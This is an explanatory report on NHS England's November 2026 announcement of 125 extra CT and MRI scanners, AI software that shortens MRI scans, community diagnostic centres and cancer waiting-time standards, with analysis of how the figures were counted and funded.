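# The NHS in England's 125 extra CT and MRI scanners and its use of AI to speed up MRI

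## How the NHS arranges a cancer scan, and what was announced

On 3 November 2026, the UK government's Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England, which oversees the health service, reported that the NHS had 125 more CT and MRI scanners in March 2026 than in March 2024. The scanners were already in place when these figures were announced. The department's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) also reports that community diagnostic centres (CDCs), NHS sites for planned tests and scans separate from emergency hospital work, carried out nearly 2.2 million CT and MRI scans in the year to March 2026, a million more than in the year to March 2024. Of the MRI scanners able to run AI acceleration software, 54% had it. The software shortens scans by forming an image from less measured data.

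The NHS in England did about 710,000 CT scans and 410,000 MRI scans in March 2026, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Statistical Release 23rd July 2026* (2026). An extra million scans a year is a little less than the combined total for that month.

### Who does what

The department sets policy and secures the funding. Karin Smyth, the health minister who spoke for the government in the announcement, said in February 2026 that the 2025 Spending Review contained £6 billion of additional capital over five years. It was to pay for new CDCs, new hospital scanners, replacements for the oldest MRI machines and MRI acceleration software, as well as surgical and urgent care capacity. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked for more detail and was still waiting for it in June.

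NHS England defines the waiting-time standards, writes model timetables for suspected cancers and collects the statistics. The figure of 125 comes from its yearly count of imaging equipment, the *National Imaging Data Collection*. Trusts, the NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals, staff the scanners, book the patients and report the results. Community diagnostic centres (CDCs), often on or near a high street, take only planned patients, so emergency arrivals cannot delay a booked scan.

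The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes the clinical guidelines on which patients GPs should refer for suspected cancer and which tests those patients should have. Cancer alliances coordinate cancer services across the trusts in an area. Under *The National Cancer Plan for England*, which the UK government published in February 2026, the alliances and NHS regional teams are to step in at trusts that persistently perform badly.

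### What the two machines show

A CT (computed tomography) scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer builds them into cross-sections of the body. It gives clear pictures of bones and of organs such as the liver, pancreas and kidneys, and it is quick. The NHS's patient guide, *CT scan*, gives a scan time of 10 to 20 minutes. Cancer Research UK's *Tests and scans* gives 5 to 30 minutes, plus another 15 to 30 minutes in the department afterwards. The X-rays carry a very small risk of causing cancer in people who have many scans, so doctors weigh that risk before ordering one.

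An MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves instead of X-rays, and is particularly good at distinguishing one soft tissue from another. It is also slow and loud. The NHS's *MRI scan* gives the usual time as 15 minutes to an hour, during which the patient has to lie still in a short tunnel. A modern CT machine produces its pictures in seconds, so most of a CT visit is spent getting the patient ready and off the table again. In MRI, the measuring takes up much of the visit, so software that speeds it up can shorten the visit.

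The department lists lung, brain, breast and prostate cancer among the diseases that these machines help to diagnose, though doctors use them at different stages for different cancers. For lung cancer, the first test is usually a chest X-ray. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026) advises GPs to offer an urgent X-ray to people aged 40 and over who have two or more unexplained symptoms, such as a cough, tiredness or weight loss, or one if they have ever smoked. CT follows if the X-ray looks abnormal. The lung screening programme starts with a low-dose CT scan rather than an X-ray. For a suspected brain tumour, doctors prefer MRI. Breast screening relies on the mammogram, a low-dose X-ray of the breast, and some women also have an MRI. Prostate cancer is the only one of the four for which MRI is most patients' first hospital test, and CT sometimes follows to see whether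 the cancer has spread.

### One patient's path

Prostate cancer is therefore a good example to follow. NHS England's *Implementing a timed prostate cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022) sets out a day-by-day timetable for diagnosing it.

Suppose a man of 62 sees his GP, who orders a blood test for PSA, a prostate protein whose level tends to rise with cancer but also with harmless conditions. If the level is above the normal range for his age, NICE recommends an urgent referral for suspected cancer. The GP should explain that most people referred this way do not have cancer. The cancer statistics do not include any wait for the GP appointment or the blood test, because the official clocks start later.

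The referral reaches a hospital, where a urologist or a specialist nurse reads it and decides whether the man can have a scan without a clinic visit first. That depends on whether the GP has sent enough information, including anything that rules out MRI, such as certain metal implants. Then someone has to find him an appointment slot, which is the time a department sets aside on a scanner for one patient, including preparation and changeover. The November announcement is about the wait for these slots. More scanners provide more slots, and shorter scans let a department fit more of them into the day.

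On the day, a radiographer, the health professional who operates the scanner, checks him for metal, positions him and runs the scan from another room. He has a multiparametric MRI, which combines several types of MRI picture, one of which usually requires an injected dye. Scanners can't be used without radiographers, and a department can be short of radiographers as well as machines.

The images then go to a radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans and writes the report. The referring doctor cannot act until the report is written. The NHS advises patients to expect MRI results in one to two weeks, and CT results can take up to four. NHS England's prostate cancer timetable is much shorter, with the first tests done and reported within three days of the decision to go ahead. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, welcomed the scanners in November but spoke of the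 need for both equipment and staff.

For the prostate, the report includes a score from 1 to 5 for how suspicious the images look. Under NICE's current rules, people who score 3 or more should be offered a biopsy, in which a urologist or specialist nurse takes tissue samples with a needle. Those who score 1 or 2 can discuss whether to have one and choose. A clear scan can help a man avoid a biopsy. About a quarter of patients avoided an immediate biopsy in PROMIS, the trial behind this approach, and about 45% did in RAPID, a later NHS programme. Scanning before a biopsy is a fairly recent practice. In 2015–16 only 51% of men with suspected prostate cancer had this type of MRI, and some of those had it after the biopsy.

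The timetable has the biopsy done by day 9, which requires an available clinic and a trained person to do it. A 2019 hospital study, *3-year experience of a dedicated prostate mpMRI pre-biopsy programme*, found that 74.5% of 833 men who had MRI first finished their tests within 28 days. Biopsy scheduling accounted for 69.7% of the delays and MRI for 22.3%. When the hospital reserved MRI slots for these men, MRI's share of the delays fell to 10.3% and the median time to complete all tests dropped from 25.5 days to 20.9. The study covers one hospital, some years before the new scanners, and the shares may well be different elsewhere. But reserving scanner slots shortened the wait there, even though biopsy scheduling was still the main cause of delay.

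Tissue samples wait in a separate queue at the laboratory. The national standard is for pathologists to report 98% of samples within 10 days, but the UK government says they did so for 68% of samples from patients on cancer pathways. The clinic can tell the man whether he has cancer only after it receives the pathologist's report. If he does, a team of specialists reviews his case and, by day 28 in the timetable, he discusses treatment with a clinician. He may then have to wait again for an operating theatre if he needs surgery, or for a treatment machine if he needs radiotherapy.

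In November 2022 NHS England began letting all GP teams order CT, ultrasound and brain MRI directly for patients whose symptoms are worrying but fall below NICE's threshold for an urgent cancer referral (NHFT Libraries, *NHS gives GP teams direct access to tests to speed up cancer diagnosis*, 2022). The aim was to complete and report those scans within four weeks, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. These patients use the same scanners as the man with the raised PSA.

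### What the waiting-time standards measure

Four standards cover different parts of this path. NHS England's *Diagnostics waiting times and activity* (2006, March 2026 version) defines the first, and NHS England's *National cancer waiting times monitoring dataset guidance* (2025) defines the other three.

| Standard | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week | A clinician requests the test | The patient has the test | Fewer than 1% of patients waiting six weeks or more |
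| 28-day | The hospital or other provider receives an urgent referral | The patient hears that it is cancer, or that it is not | 75%, rising to 80% in March 2026 |
| 31-day | Decision to treat | Treatment begins | 96% |
| 62-day | The hospital or other provider receives an urgent referral | First treatment begins | 85% |

The six-week standard applies to 15 types of test, including CT and MRI, whether or not anyone suspects cancer. It began in March 2008 as a step towards an 18-week limit on the total wait for treatment. NHS England (2025) describes it as a pledge in the NHS Constitution, which sets out patients' rights. The government has promised to meet the three cancer standards by March 2029.

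How the NHS counts waits affects how well the figures show what extra scanners achieve. The six-week clock stops when the patient is scanned, not when the images are reported, so a trust that scans everyone within six weeks has a perfect record even if it leaves the images unread for a month. A new clock starts if the patient then needs a different test, and the clock normally restarts if a patient misses an appointment. The published figure counts people still waiting at the end of each month, excluding emergency inpatients and people on planned follow-up whose next scan is not yet due.

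Six weeks is too loose a limit for someone with suspected cancer. A man who has his MRI on day 40 is within the six-week standard but has already missed the 28-day one. The 28-day standard is the better guide to his experience because it covers the scan, the report, the biopsy and the laboratory work. However, it counts all-clears and diagnoses alike, and all-clears are more common and often quicker to give. *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time* (Gunn and Lowes, 2025) found that only about half of the people who did have cancer were told within 28 days, at a time when the NHS was meeting the overall target almost every month.

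For suspected lung cancer, a GP may order a chest X-ray directly. If an abnormal result leads to a CT scan, NHS England allows the hospital to take over the patient's care without a second referral. The 28-day and 62-day clocks then start when a clinician has looked at the CT result and passed the patient on to specialist care. Because the scan happens before the clocks start, a faster CT scan would help the patient a good deal but wouldn't change either cancer figure.

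### Two kinds of AI

The November announcement concerns AI acceleration software. The software is used when the scanner turns its measurements into a picture, and is meant to produce a usable picture from a shorter scan. It does not look for disease. The department reported that it lets services carry out 14% more scans on average. Every trust is to have the chance to upgrade its compatible scanners by 2029, and the department estimated that a full rollout would allow up to 162,000 more checks a year.

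AI reading software marks or scores areas of a finished scan that may be disease. The NHS is also expanding its use of this software, under separate schemes that are easy to confuse with the MRI one. In June 2026 the government announced £20 million to bring AI tools for chest X-rays to every trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). In October NICE proposed in draft guidance that the NHS use five products that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI while researchers gather evidence on them for two years, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) covers a trial launched later in November that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women.

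Acceleration software can shorten the wait for a scanner, but a radiologist must then read every extra scan it makes possible. Reading software might help with that work if it saves radiologists time. If reading software marks the wrong spot, the radiologist can still check the original picture. An error by acceleration software would be in the picture itself, and in routine use there is no slower, fully measured scan of the same patient to compare it with.

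## How the 125 extra scanners were counted

The figure of 125 is the difference between the yearly counts for March 2024 and March 2026. Trusts tell NHS England what imaging equipment they had in March, and NHS England publishes the results in the National Imaging Data Collection (NIDC).

NHS England lists the machines by trust, including acute trusts, which run general hospitals, and specialist trusts, which focus on a field such as cancer or heart disease. It also groups them by integrated care board, the body that plans NHS services for an area, and by imaging network, a group of trusts that work together on scanning. Trusts also supply figures on staff, costs, bought-in services and the amount of scanning they do, but the publication concentrates on the equipment. It does not show how many hours a week each trust runs its scanners.

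The figures come out late because trusts report on a year that has already ended. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care told an MP in a written answer, *Tomography* (2026), that trusts could still submit their 2025/26 returns. NHS England published the results on 3 November, seven months after the date they describe. The previous count, for March 2025, took longer and came out in February 2026, according to Smyth (2026) in *Ultrasonics*. The department combined the November announcement with news of a £19.2 million community diagnostic centre for Manchester and Trafford. That centre officially opened on 29 October 2026, so its scanners are among the 125 only if they were in place by March 2026.

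### Which machines are in the count

NHS England's web page on the collection gives no rule for counting scanners that a trust leases, mobile scanners that are on site for part of the month, or scanners that a private company owns and staffs on an NHS site. Older figures show how much such rules can affect the count. For 2021/22, the Department of Health and Social Care reported 581 CT scanners in NHS hospital settings and, separately, 78 in CDCs and 43 that served the Targeted Lung Health Checks, the forerunner of the national lung screening programme. Of those 43, 33 were mobile.

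Adding the three groups gives about 700 scanners. This total is rough because the figures may not refer to the same date and a mobile scanner could be counted twice. The gap between 581 and 700 comes purely from the choice of what to include, and it is nearly as large as the whole increase of 125. The department also warned that several lung-check sites might share one mobile scanner, so counting sites with a scanner would give a higher number than counting scanners.

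The total must now include CDC machines, since the department says that 107 of the 125 went to CDCs. If some trusts had started listing their CDC scanners only after March 2024, part of the increase would come from better record-keeping. The announcement gives no sign of this and describes the 107 machines as new. Readers could check the trust-by-trust files, for instance by looking for a trust whose total jumped in a year when it installed no new scanners.

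When a private company scans NHS patients as a subcontractor, the NHS's Diagnostic Imaging Dataset, which is separate from the NIDC, credits the scans to the NHS organisation that hired the company. It does this even if the company provides all the staff, equipment and premises. *Understanding independent diagnostics services*, from the Independent Healthcare Providers Network (IHPN), which represents these companies, argues that this hides what its members contribute. The complaint is about scans, and trusts may well record machines differently in the NIDC. Still, some NHS scans could come from machines that no trust lists, so dividing the number of scans by the number of scanners may overestimate how much each NHS machine is used.

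### How large the increase is

The department announced the increase without giving the totals before and after it. Its July 2026 answer gives the total for 2024/25, the year in between, as 1,413 scanners (757 CT and 656 MRI). If the fleet did not shrink in either year, the March 2024 total was between 1,288 and 1,413, because adding 125 has to bring it to at least 1,413 by March 2026. So the increase was between 8.8% and 9.7% of the March 2024 fleet. England has roughly 58 million people, so this is about two extra scanners per million.

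The announcement also omits how many of the 125 scanners are CT and how many are MRI. The two are not interchangeable for patients. For example, a man with a raised PSA needs an MRI, so an extra CT scanner doesn't shorten his wait.

Earlier counts help to show whether this growth is fast. *CT/MRI scanners* (Healthcare Market News, 2002) reports the minister Yvette Cooper's figures for December 2001. Quince (2023), in *Tomography*, took CT figures for four later years from the NIDC's database, which goes back further than the published files.

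| Date | CT scanners | MRI scanners | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | about 285 | about 190 | In working use in the NHS in England |
| 2017/18 | 478 | not given | NHS hospital settings |
| 2018/19 | 493 | not given | NHS hospital settings |
| 2019/20 | 518 | not given | NHS hospital settings |
| 2020/21 | 573 | not given | NHS hospital settings |
| 2021/22 | 581 | not given | NHS hospital settings |
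| 2024/25 | 757 | 656 | England, by NHS trust |

The fleet roughly tripled from about 475 machines in late 2001 to 1,413 in March 2025, growing by an average of 4.8% a year. The 125 extra scanners are an increase of 8.8% to 9.7% over two years, or 4.3% to 4.7% a year, so the NHS has been adding scanners at about its usual pace. The long-run rate is probably a little overstated, because the 2024/25 total seems to include types of site that the older totals left out. The CT figures for 2017/18 to 2020/21 avoid that problem because they all cover hospital settings. They rose by 95 in three years, or about 32 a year. The 125 extra scanners amount to 62 or 63 a year for CT and MRI combined, so if about half were CT scanners, the NHS added about as many of those each year as before.

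The NHS's imaging workload has been growing a little faster than the scanner fleet. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) counts 49.9 million tests in the year to March 2025, 5.9% more than the year before. That total covers every kind of imaging, including X-rays and ultrasound, so it is only a rough guide to demand for CT and MRI.

### Replacements and the age of the fleet

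The 125 is a net increase, calculated as the difference between two totals, so a trust that replaces an old MRI scanner with a new one adds nothing to it. The department and Smyth both speak of 125 new scanners, but the NHS will have bought more than that over the two years, because some replaced machines it retired.

*Tomography* (Smyth, 2025), a written answer from September 2025, cites 2021 guidance from NHS England that gives ten years as the best replacement cycle for CT and MRI scanners. The Royal College of Radiologists and the Society of Radiographers helped to write the guidance. To keep to that cycle with a fleet of 1,300 to 1,400, the NHS has to replace 130 to 140 scanners a year, more than twice the yearly net increase. The 125 extra scanners will require another 12 or 13 replacements a year.

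The NHS has not kept to the cycle. In March 2024, 17% of its CT and MRI scanners, or between 220 and 240 machines, were more than ten years old. Smyth presented this as an improvement. Trusts are supposed to pay for replacements from their own capital budgets, but over five years the government had also provided about £260 million to replace failing and outdated scanners.

Newer figures could show a smaller share of old scanners even if the NHS had replaced none of them. If every old scanner had stayed in use after March 2024 and no others had passed ten years old, adding 125 new scanners would still have cut the share from 17% to about 15.5%.

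Katharine Halliday, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said in Digital Health's *UK ranks lowest internationally for number of scanners per million* (2024) that old machines are slower, produce poorer images and give higher doses of radiation. (The last point applies only to CT.) Replacing an old scanner can therefore let a department scan more people without increasing its number of scanners. NHS England now includes AI acceleration software in its specification for replacement MRI scanners, and Smyth expected the software to cut some scan times by 30%. A hospital that replaced a worn-out MRI scanner with one of these could offer more appointments, but the new scanner would not count towards the 125.

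### Diagnostic centres and hospitals

Of the 125 extra scanners, 107 (86%) went to CDCs. That leaves a net increase of 18 everywhere else, or nine a year across all the hospitals in England. Trusts may have replaced many hospital scanners in that time, but they added few.

Someone who arrives at A&E with a suspected stroke, or who needs a scan while on a ward, cannot use a CDC and depends on the hospital's own machines. These patients benefit indirectly if planned scans move to a CDC and free up slots at the hospital. How much they benefit depends on whether CDCs take over scans that hospitals used to do or mainly scan people who would otherwise have waited, which cannot be determined from the number of machines.

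The department's announcement gave no regional breakdown, but the NIDC files allow one by trust, care board and imaging network. Comparing areas is difficult because patients cross boundaries, and a trust with a specialist cancer or brain centre needs more scanners per local resident than one without. A fair comparison would also need the number of people each area refers and the hours its machines run.

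### Other countries and the pledge to double

The UK came last for scanners per million people in an international comparison that Digital Health reported in 2024. England had 1,413 CT and MRI scanners in March 2025, or about 24 per million people. An increase of two per million over two years is small from such a low starting point, particularly if other countries were also buying scanners.

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised to double the number of NHS CT and MRI scanners. Measured from March 2024, that would require between 1,288 and 1,413 more machines. The NHS has added 125, a little under a tenth of the increase required, and at the same rate would take more than 20 years to double the number.

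The government has not been eager to measure its progress this way. In October 2025 an MP asked what progress it had made on doubling the number of scanners. Smyth's reply, *Tomography* (2025), listed the funding and pointed to the latest NIDC figures, which were for March 2024, four months before Labour took office. In February 2026 another MP, citing the government's 10-year plan for the NHS, asked what the department was doing to double scanner capacity. Capacity is a looser target, because faster scans and longer opening hours count towards it. Smyth's reply, *Tomography* (2026), again described the funding. Neither reply gave a starting figure or a deadline.

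Halliday welcomed the pledge in 2024 but wanted the government to work out with clinicians where the machines should go and who would staff them. Her college also recommended that trusts and imaging networks buy scanners jointly, to get bulk discounts, and agree a routine for renewing them.

### Where the money came from

The department did not say in November which budgets had paid for the 125. The dates of the funding decisions give a rough idea.

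Labour took office in July 2024, four months into the two-year period. The previous Conservative government had already committed £2.3 billion to diagnostics over three years, according to a written answer from October 2023 (UK Parliament, 2023). The money was meant to raise the number of CDCs to as many as 160 by March 2025, and the rest was for imaging, endoscopy (tests with a camera inside the body), lung and breast screening, and digital systems. Stephenson (2024), then a health minister, repeated the plan in January 2024.

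Smyth (2025), in *Radiology*, reported that 169 CDCs were operating by June 2025. Most of the CDC programme was therefore settled before the change of government, and since 107 of the 125 scanners went to CDCs, earlier decisions probably account for a good part of the increase. Calculating the exact share would require the order date of each machine, because a centre can open with one scanner and get another two years later. The plan for AI software also predates the change of government. In its Budget of 6 March 2024, the Conservative government announced that it would upgrade more than 100 MRI scanners with AI, and Stephenson (2024) answered a question about the plan in *Magnetic Resonance Imagers*.

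Labour's first Budget followed on 30 October 2024. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR reacts to the Autumn 2024 Budget* (2024) puts the extra capital for health (money for buildings and equipment) at £3.1 billion over two years. Smyth said in her June 2025 answer that £1.65 billion would go into hospital and emergency care in 2025/26, including new scanners. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Scanners, shortfalls and stark statistics* gives £1.5 billion for scanners, surgical hubs and hospital beds. Neither figure shows how much went to scanners alone. The £1.65 billion was for the year that began in April 2025, so it can only have helped pay for machines that arrived in the second half of the period.

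For the same year, Smyth gave a more specific figure of £600 million for diagnostics, which she counted as part of the £6 billion in the 2025 Spending Review. This money was for replacements as well as extra machines, so some of it will have gone on machines that did not add to the total. In October 2025 Smyth promised to set out the allocations in due course, and she repeated the promise on 3 March 2026, with less than a month of the financial year left. Local NHS bodies also had more than £4 billion of general capital in 2025/26, which they could use to replace scanners.

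These sums should not be added together, because several cover the same year and overlapping purposes, and ministers tend to announce money more than once. In June 2026, for example, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Tomography* (2026) cited a £2.3 billion investment in diagnostics as proof of the government's commitment. The Conservatives had used the same figure in 2023, and the department did not explain whether it was the same money.

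Scanners bought with newer funding will appear only in later counts. In April 2026 the government announced £237 million for four new CDCs and improvements to 32 existing ones. According to Pharmacy Business' *Govt to invest £237m to provide tests, scans nearer home*, the new centres are in Gorton, Luton, Boston and Bideford, and 17 of the existing ones will get extra rooms and equipment such as CT, MRI and ultrasound scanners. The autumn 2025 Budget offered less for scanners. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR responds to Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) welcomed £300 million of capital for NHS technology, including digital tools to reduce doctors' paperwork.

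The latest Budget, however, took £1 billion from the health department's capital budget over four years to pay for defence, as HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026) reported. This was on 28 October 2026, six days before the department announced the 125 scanners. Spread evenly, the cut is £250 million a year, slightly more than the whole CDC package of April. *Budget set to cut NHS capital funds* (2026), from The Lowdown, a news site run by the campaign group NHS Support Federation, links the cut to a £15 billion defence plan for which most departments are giving up 1% of their capital. It puts the NHS's repair bill at more than £17 billion. Building repairs and scanner replacements both need capital funding, and the four years of cuts overlap with the period to 2029 in which every trust is supposed to get the chance to upgrade its MRI scanners.

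## Community diagnostic centres and the extra million scans

The million extra scans in the government's headline were all done in CDCs. The Department of Health and Social Care counted nearly 2.2 million CDC scans in the year to March 2026, which implies about 1.2 million in the year to March 2024. Across the NHS in England, CT and MRI scans rose by about 1.75 million over the same two years. It is harder to work out how many of the CDC scans would otherwise have been done in a hospital.

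### Why the NHS separated planned scans from emergencies

Before CDCs existed, most people who needed a planned test went to an acute hospital, which also did emergency tests (Healthwatch, *A local diagnosis*, 2024).

Jim Mackey, the chief executive of NHS England, told MPs on the Public Accounts Committee that the change was made because hospitals sometimes moved or cancelled booked scans when emergency patients came in (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Emergencies take up staff as well as machines, and Sivey and Wen describe the centres as a way to ring-fence both in *The effect of community diagnostic centres on volume and waiting time* (2024).

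The plan came from a review that NHS England commissioned in 2019 from Mike Richards, a former national cancer director. His report, *Diagnostics: Recovery and Renewal*, came out in 2020, and one of its aims was to keep people with Covid-19 away from patients having routine tests. According to UCLPartners' *Community diagnostic hubs*, the plan was for three centres per million people. That means about 174 centres for England's population of roughly 58 million, and the NHS has set up 170.

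Richards also thought England had too few machines. He cited 2017 figures that ranked it 34th of 38 developed countries for CT and MRI scanners per person, with less than half the density of France or Spain. Because new machines need staff, the plan called for 2,000 more radiologists and 4,000 more radiographers.

### What the NHS has built

The first centres opened in July 2021. The total depends on whether temporary sites count. In a September 2025 letter, Jones and Mackey (2025), the most senior officials at the department and NHS England, told MPs that 165 centres were live in August 2024. Government auditors had earlier put the number for that month at 137. By March 2025 there were 169 centres, 148 of them in their permanent location. The latest full count, also in the letter, is 170 centres, including 154 on their permanent site and one temporarily closed until its new building was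 ready. Hornbeck (2026), in *NHS's CDC programme*, was still listing construction milestones in March 2026, including at Slough.

The centres vary in layout, services and opening hours. NHS Providers' *Community diagnostic centres* describes three models: a standard centre with a minimum set of tests, a large one that adds endoscopy and has several scanners, and a central hub with smaller "spokes" in other community buildings. In September 2025, 98 of the 170 centres were open 12 hours a day, seven days a week. The government announced soon afterwards that this number had reached 100.

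The Manchester and Trafford centre opened in October 2026 and cost £19.2 million. The national programme had spent about £2.2 billion on CDCs and other diagnostic equipment by early 2025, or £13 million for each of the 170 centres, so Manchester and Trafford was more expensive than most. It opened too late to contribute to the 2.2 million scans, unless it was already working from temporary premises.

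CDCs are also meant to save patients a hospital visit. Traditionally, a GP refers someone to a consultant, who orders a scan, and the patient returns for it another day. Mark Cubbon, who runs planned care, cancer and diagnostics at NHS England, told the Public Accounts Committee about "straight-to-test" arrangements, under which patients with certain conditions have the scan first and see a consultant only if they need to. There is little sign so far that GPs are ordering a larger share of scans themselves. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) shows that GPs directly requested 14% of brain MRI scans and 13% of chest and abdominal CT scans in March 2026, the same shares as a year earlier. These figures cover hospitals as well as CDCs, and they may not count patients whom a hospital sends straight to a scan after reading the GP's letter.

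Private companies do some of the scanning, but it is hard to say how much of the CDC total is theirs because official statistics credit subcontracted scans to the trust that hired them. The Independent Healthcare Providers Network's survey of private providers, published in *The Missing Picture*, puts their share of NHS scans in all settings at 8% for CT and over 30% for MRI in 2025/26. The network wants its members to have more NHS work, so the figures need some caution. But if they are even roughly right, the NHS relies on private firms far more for MRI than for CT. The network also reports that NHS England expects private providers to supply 35% of the diagnostic capacity needed between 2026/27 and 2028/29.

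### Could 107 scanners do a million scans?

To produce a million scans a year, each of the 107 extra machines that went to CDCs would have to do about 9,350, or 26 a day if it runs every day. In a centre that opens for 12 hours, that is one scan every 28 minutes. If the centre opens only five days a week, each machine would have to do 36 a day. This is manageable for CT, but very difficult for MRI, where a scan can take up to an hour.

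In 2024/25 the NHS did about 13.6 million CT and MRI scans and had 1,413 scanners, an average of 9,600 scans per machine (11,600 for CT and 7,300 for MRI). That average is probably too high, because some scans took place on private machines that trusts don't list. If the count included no private providers' machines, the average would fall to about 8,100. At these rates, 107 machines working for a full year would do between 870,000 and 1.03 million scans, so the new scanners could just about account for the extra million.

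But the machines were not all there for the full year, because the NHS added them over two years. If they arrived at a steady pace, half were in place by March 2025 and the other half worked for an average of six months in the following year. That is equivalent to about 80 machines working all year, which would have done 650,000 to 770,000 scans at the national average.

Older centres can explain much of the rest. In March 2024, the last month of the baseline year, CDCs did 64,873 CT and 50,069 MRI scans, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Statistical Report* (2024). Twelve months at that rate is 1.38 million scans, about 180,000 more than the CDC total for the year to March 2024, because many centres had opened or were still increasing their activity during that year. CDCs would therefore have recorded 180,000 "extra" scans over the next twelve months even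 if they had added no machines and done no more scans per month than in March.

That leaves between 50,000 and 170,000 scans, which longer opening hours, fuller lists and AI-shortened MRI scans could easily account for. These figures are rough and depend heavily on when the machines arrived. Some of the 107 may also have replaced hired mobile scanners when a centre moved into its permanent building, in which case part of their work was not new.

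Nearly all the increase in CT and MRI scans at CDCs came after the summer of 2024. HSJ reported that CDCs did about 113,000 of these scans in August 2024, slightly fewer than in March. The monthly average for the year to March 2026 was about 183,000.

### Extra scans or moved scans

If a hospital sends outpatients to a nearby CDC and scans fewer people itself, it has moved scans without adding any. *Over-optimistic assumptions leave recovery programme off target*, from HFMA, the association for NHS finance staff, reports that a parliamentary committee worried about this early on and asked NHS England to show how much CDC activity was additional and how much was displaced from elsewhere.

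To deal with the problem, NHS England asked CDCs, for its March 2024 statistics, to leave out services that had moved there from existing sites, so that only additional activity was counted. This rule works if a hospital closes a scanning service and reopens it in a CDC, but not if the hospital keeps its scanner and starts sending some patients to a CDC. The department also did not say in November whether its 2.2 million figure follows the same rule.

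National totals are a better test because they don't change when a scan moves from a hospital to a CDC. NHS England publishes two sets of totals. One comes from the monthly return on waiting times, and its latest annual figures are in NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026). The other, the Diagnostic Imaging Dataset, comes from the systems radiology departments use to manage their work. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2023/24* (2024) gives figures for the earlier year.

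| Source and year | CT scans | MRI scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting times return, 2023/24 | 8.14 million | 4.31 million | 12.45 million |
| Waiting times return, 2025/26 | 9.21 million | 5.01 million | 14.22 million |
| Increase | 13.1% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Imaging dataset, 2023/24 | 7.68 million | 4.42 million | 12.10 million |
| Imaging dataset, 2025/26 (provisional) | 8.80 million | 5.04 million | 13.84 million |
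| Increase | 14.6% | 14.2% | 14.4% |

The two sources give different numbers of scans, especially for CT, but almost the same increase, at 1.77 million and 1.75 million. CDCs account for a million of the increase, or about 57%. Their share of all CT and MRI scans rose from just under 10% to about 15%.

Outside CDCs, scans rose by about 770,000, or 7%. If CDCs had mainly taken work from hospitals, scans there should have fallen. Hospitals managed the increase with only 18 more scanners, so they must have used their machines more intensively, replaced slow ones with faster ones or paid private companies to help.

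Some planned scans probably did move to the diagnostic centres, and the hospitals then filled the free slots. Mackey gave the Public Accounts Committee much the same account. He said NHS England had been "very concerned" at the start about merely changing where tests took place, but the total had grown substantially. He added that rising demand, including from emergency patients, had quickly used up the new capacity.

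The extra million scans are real, but scan numbers were growing about as fast before there were any CDCs. The number of CT and MRI scans in the imaging dataset grew by an average of 7.2% a year between 2013/14 and 2019/20, and by 7.0% a year between 2023/24 and 2025/26. If hospitals could have kept up the old rate without CDCs, the NHS would have done about as many scans as it did. They would have needed more scanners and staff, and since the money went to CDCs instead, nobody can know how well they would have managed.

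### What evaluations have found

Sivey and Wen, two health economists at the University of York, tried to separate the effect of CDCs from this general growth. They used monthly figures for 182 NHS trusts from April 2018 to January 2023 and looked at 64 centres that opened between July 2021 and June 2022. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in activity at trusts that opened a CDC with the change over the same months at trusts that had not. This cancels out anything that affected all trusts alike, such as a wave of Covid-19.

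Sivey and Wen found that opening a CDC led to about 635 (6%) more planned tests a month at the trust. The effect took about six months to appear, perhaps because centres were not fully working on their official opening day. About 165 of the extra tests were MRI scans. The estimate for CT was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Those 165 MRI scans a month come to about 2,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what the average NHS MRI scanner does. The early centres may have had a scanner for only part of the week, or they may have scanned many people who would otherwise have gone to the hospital. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

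The estimate is also fragile. It was 1,802 tests a month in the simplest version of the analysis, but fell to 635 when Sivey and Wen allowed for trusts already following different trends, with a margin of error from about 60 to 1,210. When they repeated the analysis using hospital outpatient records, they found no effect, which they thought was because those records miss much of what CDCs do. Waiting times did not fall either, possibly because GPs and patients asked for more tests once they were easier to get. The data end more than a year before the period in which the NHS added the 125 scanners.

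The National Audit Office's *NHS England's 2022 elective care transformation programmes did not meet all targets* (2025) found that CDCs had increased their work as planned, from 7% of waiting-list tests in 2023 to 13% in 2024. The Public Accounts Committee was harsher in November 2025. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Billions spent to tackle NHS waiting lists*, the committee found that diagnostics had fallen 3.6 million tests short and that the government had approved the spending without any focus on outcomes for patients. Both findings can be true because demand, as Cubbon had told the committee in September, grew far beyond what NHS England had modelled. CDCs could therefore keep to their own plan while the NHS still did too few tests to bring waits down.

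#### Cost and staff

Sivey and Wen did not estimate what an extra test cost. *The Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Community Diagnostic Centres* (2024) reviewed 20 studies of 12 diagnostic centres and found mixed evidence, much of it from weak studies. Most of the centres were inside hospitals and dealt only with cancer, and the search for studies ended in August 2022, so the review offers little evidence about England's CDCs. It did suggest that value for money may depend on whether a centre runs at full capacity.

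A rough calculation for Manchester and Trafford shows why. The average CDC did about 13,000 CT and MRI scans in 2025/26. If the new centre does as many each year, and the NHS spreads the £19.2 million over ten years, the capital cost is about £150 per scan, excluding staff. With half as many scans, it is about £300. The real figure should be lower, since the building will last longer than ten years and CDCs do other tests too, but scans at an underused centre would still be expensive.

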